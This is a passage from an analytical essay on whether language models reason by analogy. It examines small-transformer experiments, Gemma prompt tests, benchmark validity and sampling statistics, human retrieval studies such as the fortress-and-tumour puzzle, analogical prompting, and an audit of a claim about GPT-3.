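With 10,000 labels, almost every label marks only one link. Every entity is linked to every other, so only the labels can show which entities correspond. If the second set had new labels, each marking a single link, all 10! = 3,628,800 ways of pairing the two sets would fit equally well.

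Several of the experiments help to separate the two explanations:

| Change to the task | Elimination predicts | Matching labels predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels instead of 10,000 | No effect | Harder | Failure |
| Random errors in the copied labels | No effect | Worse as errors increase | Worse as errors increase |
| Many atomic facts removed | No effect | Harder | Failure |
| 50 pairs, a tenth held out | About 20 per cent right | Success possible | Success |
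| Nine of ten pairs held out | Failure | Success possible | Failure |

The first four results make elimination an unlikely explanation. In the fourth row, for example, elimination would leave five entities and no way to choose between them. All four results fit a network that uses shared labels.

The failure with 100 labels also shows a limit of what the network learned. Every counterpart could still be identified from the data, because counterparts share all nine of their outgoing labels, while other pairs of entities share only 0.81 labels on average. Having only 100 labels would hardly affect a solver that compared whole sets of them. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a variety of relations is essential for telling entities apart, but this seems to be true of their network rather than of the task.

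Unique labels can't fully explain the network's success, though. It still succeeded with 100 entities and 10,000 labels, where only about 79 per cent of links have a unique label. Each entity then shares 49 outgoing labels with its counterpart, which may make up for the repeated ones.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. With nine pairs held out, only one analogical fact remains in training. A solver that had already matched the sets by their relations could work out what f means from that one fact. The network evidently needed more facts, either to learn f or to align the two sets. Elimination would also fail here, so this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

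The compositional test has a similar shortcut. To complete "A 4821 17", a network can ignore 4821. Label 17 leads only to C or R, and A shows that the answer is in the first set. The early success on compositional facts is therefore weak evidence that the network follows a chain of two links. With 100 labels the shortcut often fails, but the network still learned compositional facts, so it may do more than use the shortcut in some conditions.

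Matching labels is still a simple kind of relational mapping. The Structure-Mapping Engine also pairs relations by name, but it then has to choose between competing mappings, whereas here one label can be enough to determine the mapping.

The network also gets help from f, which signals that a counterpart exists and when to look for one. In a variant without f, the network received three entities from one set and the counterparts of two of them, and had to supply the third counterpart. It could learn this task, but was less accurate.

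The experiments show that a one-layer transformer can learn to complete a new pair of counterparts when the two sets share their relation labels and the training includes enough other pairs. This refutes the claim that such a network can only repeat pairs it has seen.

### From the small network to Gemma

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They put a tiny version of the task into a prompt. In its barest form it reads "1a2, 1b3. 6a4, 6b7. 1~6, 3~", and the answer is 7, because b links 1 to 3 and 6 to 7. They tried four wordings on the smaller model:

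| Wording | Right answer | Its probability | Model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, with markers around each number | 7 | 0.74 | 7 |
| Sets renumbered so that adding 3 always works | 6 | 0.71 | 6 |
| In the format of the small network's facts | 7 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Without markers | 7 | 0.09 | 6 |

The researchers rejected the second wording because simple addition solves it. The model succeeded on one of the other three. The researchers suggest that familiar associations with letters such as "r" interfered in the third wording, and that the markers help the model keep track of entities. Both explanations are plausible, but a success that depends so much on wording is poor evidence of a general mechanism.

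Even the main version has an easy solution, because the 3 and the 7 both come straight after b and each is the last number in its sentence. Comparing it with a version that swaps "6a4" and "6b7" would have taken little effort and shown whether the model relied on position in the sentence.

The longer prompts are even weaker evidence. In the longest, with seven entities in each set, the counterparts of the first six are 9, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the model has to supply the seventh. Counting gives the answer, 14, and so does picking the only entity in the second set that still has no partner.

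In both Gemma models, the Dirichlet energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed the same pattern, as did the 9-billion-parameter Gemma on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language. For E-KAR, the researchers measured only the distance between the given pair and the right option, so we can't tell whether that option moved closer than the wrong ones did.

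The match with the small network is also weaker than it sounds. The small network's embeddings aligned during training, whereas Gemma's activity changes from layer to layer within a single prompt. The evidence from Gemma also covers only the distance between counterparts, not the addition of f. Yang and colleagues' experiments on pretrained models gave causal evidence for a different process, in which separate heads find roles and retrieve tokens. Vector addition is therefore still only a hypothesis about pretrained models. They may use both processes, or vector addition may be specific to small networks trained with an f token.

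### A theorem about shared properties

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, use mathematics to study when a simplified transformer can draw an analogy. They define an analogical argument as one that infers a further shared property from known shared properties. Their example has three training facts and one conclusion:

1. A finch has feathers.
2. A pika has feathers.
3. A pika is a bird.
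4. Therefore, a finch is a bird.

Pikas are in fact small mammals related to rabbits, but the theorem is about whether a property transfers, not whether the conclusion is true.

Their main theorem states that if the network trains on all three kinds of fact together, then with high probability it reaches a point where it fits the training facts and makes no errors on the conclusions. The proof has three steps:

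1. "Finch" and "pika" both have to produce the answer "feathers". Early in training, this pushes their internal vectors in the same direction.
2. A later layer learns to produce "bird" from the vector for "pika".
3. The vector for "finch" is now almost the same, so the later layer produces "bird" for it too.

Suppose the vectors end up as (3, 0.1) for "pika" and (3, −0.1) for "finch". If the later layer scores "bird" by adding the first number to half of the second, pika gets 3.05 and finch gets 2.95. If every other answer scores below 2, the model answers "bird" for both.

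The theorem needs strong assumptions. All tokens start with embeddings at right angles to one another, and the layers train one after the other. The facts about shared properties have to appear more often than the others, though in experiments equal numbers worked as well. The embeddings also need at least a constant times

m³nN² / λ⁶

dimensions, where *N* is the number of groups like finch and pika, *n* the number of training items, *m* the width of the later layer and λ a scaling factor. Since *n* grows with *N*, doubling the number of groups requires at least eight times as many dimensions. Real language models are far from this. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 tokens at right angles, and their vocabularies are many times larger.

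Two more theorems concern the order of training. The network succeeds if it learns that finches and pikas have feathers before it learns that pikas are birds. It fails if it first learns that finches have feathers and that pikas are birds, and only then that pikas have feathers. This failure is partly due to a restriction in the mathematics, because the layer that could align the two animals stops training before the network sees the last fact. The researchers therefore also trained whole networks without this restriction. The table gives the percentage of correct conclusions in their main experiments.

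| | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-2, trained on invented facts | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-1B | 73 | 86 | 53 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84 | 75 | 34 |

GPT-2 and a version of the one-layer network still failed with the last order when all their layers were trained throughout, so the effect doesn't depend on the restriction. This makes the result considerably more useful than the theorem alone.

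The evidence from the three pretrained models is weaker. Their extra training used facts about familiar things, such as that chairs and sofas are for resting and that a sofa is furniture. The models very likely already knew that a chair is furniture, and the published results don't include a score from before the extra training. Prior knowledge could therefore explain much of the success in every column, though it can't easily explain why the order made a difference.

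The internal measurements fit the theory only roughly. Llama's vectors were slightly more similar after training on all facts together than after learning the shared property first, yet the model drew fewer correct conclusions when trained on everything together. For Qwen-3-8B, the usual similarity measure barely differed between the three training orders. The expected pattern appeared once the researchers kept only the strongest fifth of the activity in certain layers, but choosing a measure after the usual one has failed makes a match easier to find.

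### Two meanings of analogy

The two studies, presented at the same conference in 2026, both describe their networks as doing "analogical reasoning", but they use the term in different senses.

| | What the two sides share | What the solver has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-mapping theory | A connected system of relations | Which parts correspond, then new relations in the target |
| Minegishi and colleagues | All relations, with identical labels | The counterpart of one entity |
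| *Feature Resemblance* | One property | A further property |

The two studies disagree most clearly about chains of facts. Minegishi and colleagues contrast analogy with composition, which joins two links. *Feature Resemblance* treats such a chain as a special case of analogy. If A leads to B and B leads to C, the network can learn that A leads to C, provided its training also includes statements that B is B. These statements align A with B just as feathers align the finch with the pika. GPT-2 completed 99.7 per cent of the chains when trained with these statements and none without them. A result about "analogical reasoning" in one study may therefore not hold under the other study's definition.

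Xu, Yan and Zhang say that their definition is consistent with Gentner's theory and covers analogies such as "A is to B as C is to D" if each pair counts as one thing. But in the theorem each thing is a single token without parts. A network that treats the sun and a planet as one token cannot match them separately with the nucleus and the electron. Having feathers is also an attribute, and Gentner's mapping drops attributes. The theorem explains how a property can spread between similar things, which is closer to ordinary generalisation than to the analogy between the solar system and the atom.

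This kind of spreading also happens whether or not the properties are related. Huang and colleagues gave five pretrained models facts about invented people. In one set, everyone who lived in a certain city spoke the expected language. In others, the link was arbitrary, such as between the country where people lived and the programming language they used. The models saw both facts for a fifth of the people and had to predict the missing one for the rest.

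The researchers ranked ten possible answers by probability, with 0 for the most likely, so a random order would put the right answer at 4.5 on average. The right answer's average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real links between cities and languages. For an arbitrary link between sports and music, it was between 0.17 and 1.28, still far better than chance. Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, which is a little harsh, since the link held for everyone in the training data. But a person would probably want a reason for the link before relying on it.

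Neither small task includes checking the inference, the last step in using an analogy, because every property and every counterpart carries over. A tester could add this step by including exceptions, such as a group of feathered animals explicitly labeled as non-birds in the training facts, and scoring whether the network avoids making the inference for them.

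## Moving from test results to a general claim

To support a general claim, a tester has to treat the tested kinds of problem as a sample of all kinds, but most tests of analogy contain very few kinds.

### Thousands of puzzles, six rules

A program can generate any number of letter-string puzzles from the six transformations in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but the extra puzzles only give a more precise measure of performance on those six transformations.

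Suppose a tester generates 1,000 puzzles from each of six rules, and a model gets 95, 90, 85, 80, 50 and 50 per cent of them right. The average is 75 per cent. For these six rules, that figure is accurate to within about 1 percentage point. For letter-string rules in general, it rests on only six results, which have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95 per cent margin is then

2.57 × 20 / √6 = 21 points

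so the average over all such rules could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 96 per cent. The multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because six results give only a rough idea of how much rules differ.

With *k* rules and *n* puzzles per rule, the standard error is about

√(20²/k + 1,540/(k·n))

where 1,540 is the average variance of single answers within a rule, counting a right answer as 100 and a wrong one as 0.

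| Rules | Puzzles per rule | Puzzles in total | 95 per cent margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 21 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 11 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 6 |

Sixty puzzles with a different rule each give a much better estimate than 6,000 puzzles from six rules.

The same arithmetic applies to domains. Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested four: matrices, letter strings, word analogies and stories. If accuracy varied between domains by 20 points, the margin of error with four domains would be about 32 points.

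Even these margins are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the tester drew the rules at random from a known list. Nobody has a list of all the relations an analogy can use, and testers tend to pick rules that are easy to program. A tester can at least write a long list of rules, draw from it at random, report accuracy for each rule and limit the claim to the kinds of rules on the list.

### Does the test measure analogy?

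Sampling more rules won't help if the test lacks construct validity, meaning it measures something other than analogy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| What the article did | Per cent of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 |
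| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compared models with people | 32.4 |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0 |

Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts that researchers define in different ways. "Analogical reasoning" is clearly one of these, since two 2026 studies of small networks used the term for different things. All the items in 12.3 per cent of the articles came from whatever data was easy to get, as did some of the items in another 27.0 per cent.

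The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer judged 46 of the articles, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Any evidence of validity counted, however weak, so the percentages probably make the field look better than it is.

Two of the standard checks use correlations. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a simple way to model both, in which an unobserved ability partly determines each score:

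score = loading × ability + error

If two tests measure the same ability and their errors are independent, the correlation between their standardized scores is the product of their loadings, where a loading is a test's correlation with the ability. If letter puzzles have a loading of 0.9 and story analogies have a loading of 0.8, the two tests should correlate at 0.72. If letter puzzles correlated just as strongly with a vocabulary test, the shared ability would probably be broader than analogy.

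### Do analogy scores rise and fall together?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu note that people who are good at verbal analogies also tend to be good at visual and mathematical ones, and they treat GPT-3's success on digit matrices as evidence of the core capabilities behind analogy. But a correlation among people need not hold among language models, which learn very differently. In the same study, GPT-3 beat students on matrices and letter strings but did clearly worse on stories.

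Nobody appears to have published scores on letter, matrix, word and story analogies for a large set of models, and the partial data are hard to interpret.

In *AnaloBench*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick which of four stories was analogous to a given one. They used the same analogies at several lengths, from one sentence to 30, so if length doesn't matter much, models' scores at different lengths should be closely correlated. Across the nine models in their main table, the correlation between scores on the shortest and longest stories is 0.68. Without GPT-4, it falls to 0.13. The other eight models scored between 18 and 32 per cent on the longest stories, where guessing gives 25, so the differences between them are mostly noise.

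Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, gave seven reasoning models questions from human exams. The models scored between 83 and 91 per cent on the analogical questions. Across models, those scores correlate at about −0.4 with scores on each of the other three types of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (inferring the best explanation). These correlations are not reliable evidence of discriminant validity, because with seven models a correlation has to exceed 0.75 in size to be statistically reliable. There were also only 379 analogical questions, so each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, and the models were similar in overall strength, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

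In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both narrative and rhetorical parallels, and two small Llama models did badly on both. Two strong models and two weak ones would produce the same pattern on almost any pair of tests. A useful study would need dozens of models, several analogy tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for any of them, and some tasks that don't involve analogy.

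### The general and the tumour

The biggest difference between a typical test and ordinary use is that the test leaves out retrieval, such as thinking of the right precedent for a new legal case. Psychologists study retrieval by comparing people who receive a hint to use earlier material with people who don't. Novick and Holyoak (1991) trace this design to *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980).

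Gick and Holyoak used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at the necessary strength they also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour. Before trying the puzzle, some people read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together.

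In one experiment, 76 per cent of people who read this story and received a hint found at least part of the solution, compared with 8 per cent of those who read no story. A third group read about a general who splits up his troops the same way, but to put on an impressive parade. With the same hint, 49 per cent of them succeeded. So even when people know which source to use, they do better if both its problem and its solution match the new case.

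Without the hint, success fell markedly. Summarising these and later experiments, Pedone and colleagues (2001) put success after the fortress story at about 30 per cent without a hint and roughly 80 per cent with one. About 10 per cent of people solved the problem without any story. If we subtract those 10 points from both figures, about 70 people in every hundred could use the story, but only about 20 of them thought of it by themselves. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that unprompted transfer is much rarer when source and target come from different fields and don't look alike, as here.

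Webb, Holyoak and Lu tried the puzzle on GPT-3. Given only the puzzle, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. It gave the right answer after the fortress story, but went back to the injection when two irrelevant stories were added. When they told it to consider the earlier stories, it picked the right one and solved the problem. These results closely resemble people's, but this was an informal check on one famous puzzle. GPT-3's training text very likely included the puzzle and its solution, and the story may just have cued the model to reproduce that solution. The story was also still in the prompt when GPT-3 solved the puzzle, and the researchers point out that the model has no memory of past episodes to search.

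### Searching a bank of 200 stories

Ye and colleagues tried to test retrieval as well. They wrote 340 short stories in 47 groups. The stories in each group share an underlying pattern, as do "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". GPT-4 expanded each story into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences. In the harder task, a model received one story and had to list the ten most analogous from a bank of 200. The last three rows of the table show the percentage of the top three stories on the list that were correct.

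| Per cent correct | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four: people | 96.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| One of four: GPT-4 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 60.7 |
| Bank of 200: GPT-4 Turbo | 42.9 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Bank of 200: Claude 2 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Bank of 200: always listing stories 1 to 10 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo could find many analogies between single sentences, but on the long stories it did no better than a program that ignores them.

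The results from Ye and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that language models lack some key mechanism for analogy. The study has no human scores for the search, because reading the bank would have taken people too long. On the four-story task, the human score for the longest stories comes from 30 questions, on which three people discussed their disagreements before settling on an answer. The 95 per cent interval for that score runs from about 56 to 86 per cent, which includes GPT-4's score.

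The long bank also filled 110,000 tokens, which was a lot for models of that period. The prompt gave "1, 2, 3" and so on up to 10 as a sample answer, and the models tended to copy it when the task was hard. Much of the failure may therefore be due to trouble with long prompts. Current models are much better at related tasks. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked analogous stories well among 20 candidates, though 20 is far fewer than 200.

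Asking a model to search a bank for an analogy also leaves out the part of retrieval that people find hardest, which is thinking to look for an analogy at all. In every question, the model is told that an analogy exists and where to look for it, much like the participants whom Gick and Holyoak told that an earlier story might help them solve a problem.

A closer copy of their experiment would give a model a long job, such as summarising 50 reports, one of which describes an invented method for routing water. Later in the same conversation, the model would get a problem that looks unrelated but that the method solves. A second group of runs would leave out the report, and a third would add a hint to use the earlier material. The gap between the runs with the hint and the original runs would measure how often the model fails to think of the report, and the runs without the report would show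 how often it solves the problem without having seen the method.

### Asking a model for its own examples

A model can also look for a source in what it learned during training. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting, which asks a model to recall a few relevant problems, solve them and then solve the new one. For example, GPT-3.5 had to find the chance that both pilots get fish when six crew members receive three fish and three steak meals at random. It first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls from a bag, then correctly calculated 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

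Accuracy rose by about 4 points on average across several models and types of task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3 per cent, compared with 33.9 when told to think step by step and 34.9 when given five fixed examples.

Yasunaga and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand, and their counts give little support to the idea, suggested by the method's name, that the model gains by mapping a recalled problem onto the new one. The recalled examples were relevant for 44 of the 50 problems that the model solved and 40 of the 50 that it didn't. They were both relevant and correctly solved for 35 of the problems it solved and 28 of those it didn't. With so few problems, chance could easily produce either difference.

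In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by asking GPT-3.5 for irrelevant examples instead. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and the last column averages five tasks in logic, time and word sorting.

| Examples the model wrote for itself | GSM8K, per cent | MATH, per cent | Other reasoning, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the problem | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
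| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, different type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Questions about photosynthesis helped the model with arithmetic more than relevant arithmetic problems did, probably because relevant examples are harder and the model made more mistakes in them. In a sample from MATH, it correctly solved 62 per cent of its own relevant examples and 86 per cent of its random maths problems. Qin and colleagues conclude that the examples' accuracy matters, not their relevance.

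Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They replaced the answers in GPT-3.5's examples with mostly correct ones from GPT-4 and repeated the test. On MATH, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 44.4 per cent with relevant examples, but only from 39.2 to 40.0 per cent with random maths problems. So relevant examples seem to help more than random ones when their answers are correct, at least on harder problems. On GSM8K the two kinds gave about the same accuracy, perhaps because the model hardly needed help there.

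"Relevant" is also a loose term in this research. Qin and colleagues measured relevance by similarity of meaning, which can be high for problems that merely share a topic. Yasunaga and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to recall superficially similar programming problems unless they first asked it to name the core concept. An example that is only superficially similar is a poor test of whether the model can use a good analogy. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and a reasoning model may recall useful examples without being told to.

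### What one more success or failure adds

Each success in a new domain makes the general claim more likely, but by less than one might expect. A model that fails in half of all domains will still succeed in four randomly chosen ones 1 time in 16. If it fails in a tenth of them, it will succeed in 20 out of 20 about 12 per cent of the time. A success also counts only if the model did not reach it by a shortcut.

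One real failure refutes the claim that a model reasons by analogy in every domain, but not the claim that it usually does. Most people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments failed to think of a story they had just read when it would have helped them solve a problem, but this doesn't show that people can't reason by analogy. A failure is more useful when the tester can say which step went wrong. People who succeed only after a hint to use the story can evidently map it to the problem, so their difficulty was in retrieving it.

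Research-level work is a much harder test than any puzzle here. In 2026, AI models solved open mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. An open problem has no published solution to recall, and its statement doesn't include the useful precedent. These results are therefore strong evidence that current models can find and combine the ideas that a hard new problem needs, at least in mathematics. They also make it implausible that models in general are unable to find relevant material unless it is given to them.

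Published proofs are much weaker evidence of how a model found them than of what it can prove. A model could reach the same proof by noticing that an argument from another field fits, or by trying hundreds of standard techniques and discarding those that fail. Published successes are also a selected sample, so calculating a success rate would require a list of all the problems the models attempted.

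### Auditing one sentence

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* states in its discussion that "GPT-3 appears to display an emergent ability to reason by analogy", a sentence that started much of the dispute. The words "appears to" add caution but don't make clear which part of the claim is uncertain, so it helps to check each part separately.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Supported? |
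|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Most tests used one version, text-davinci-003; others did less well on some tasks | For that version |
| Emergent, in the sense of untrained | The digit matrices were new, but the training text may have included other letter-string puzzles | For the matrices |
| Ability, as a capability claim | Scores above the student average on matrices and letter strings, but below it on stories | For the first two |
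| To reason by analogy, as a process claim | Difficulty patterns partly like people's; no measurements inside the model | No |
| To reason by analogy, as a general claim | Four domains, almost no retrieval, lower accuracy on unfamiliar versions | No |

Webb, Holyoak and Lu were open about most of these limits. They wrote, for example, that it was unclear whether GPT-3 performs anything like the mapping in psychological theories. Their abstract is also more careful than the discussion, since it claims only an ability to find solutions to "a broad range of analogy problems". A version that fits the evidence would be longer and less quotable:

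The text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3 solved more digit matrices than the average student at the University of California, Los Angeles, without being trained on them. It also solved more letter-string puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet and had both the source and target in the prompt. It was worse than students at matching stories by cause and effect, and its accuracy on the letter puzzles fell when other researchers changed the alphabet. How it reached its answers is unknown.
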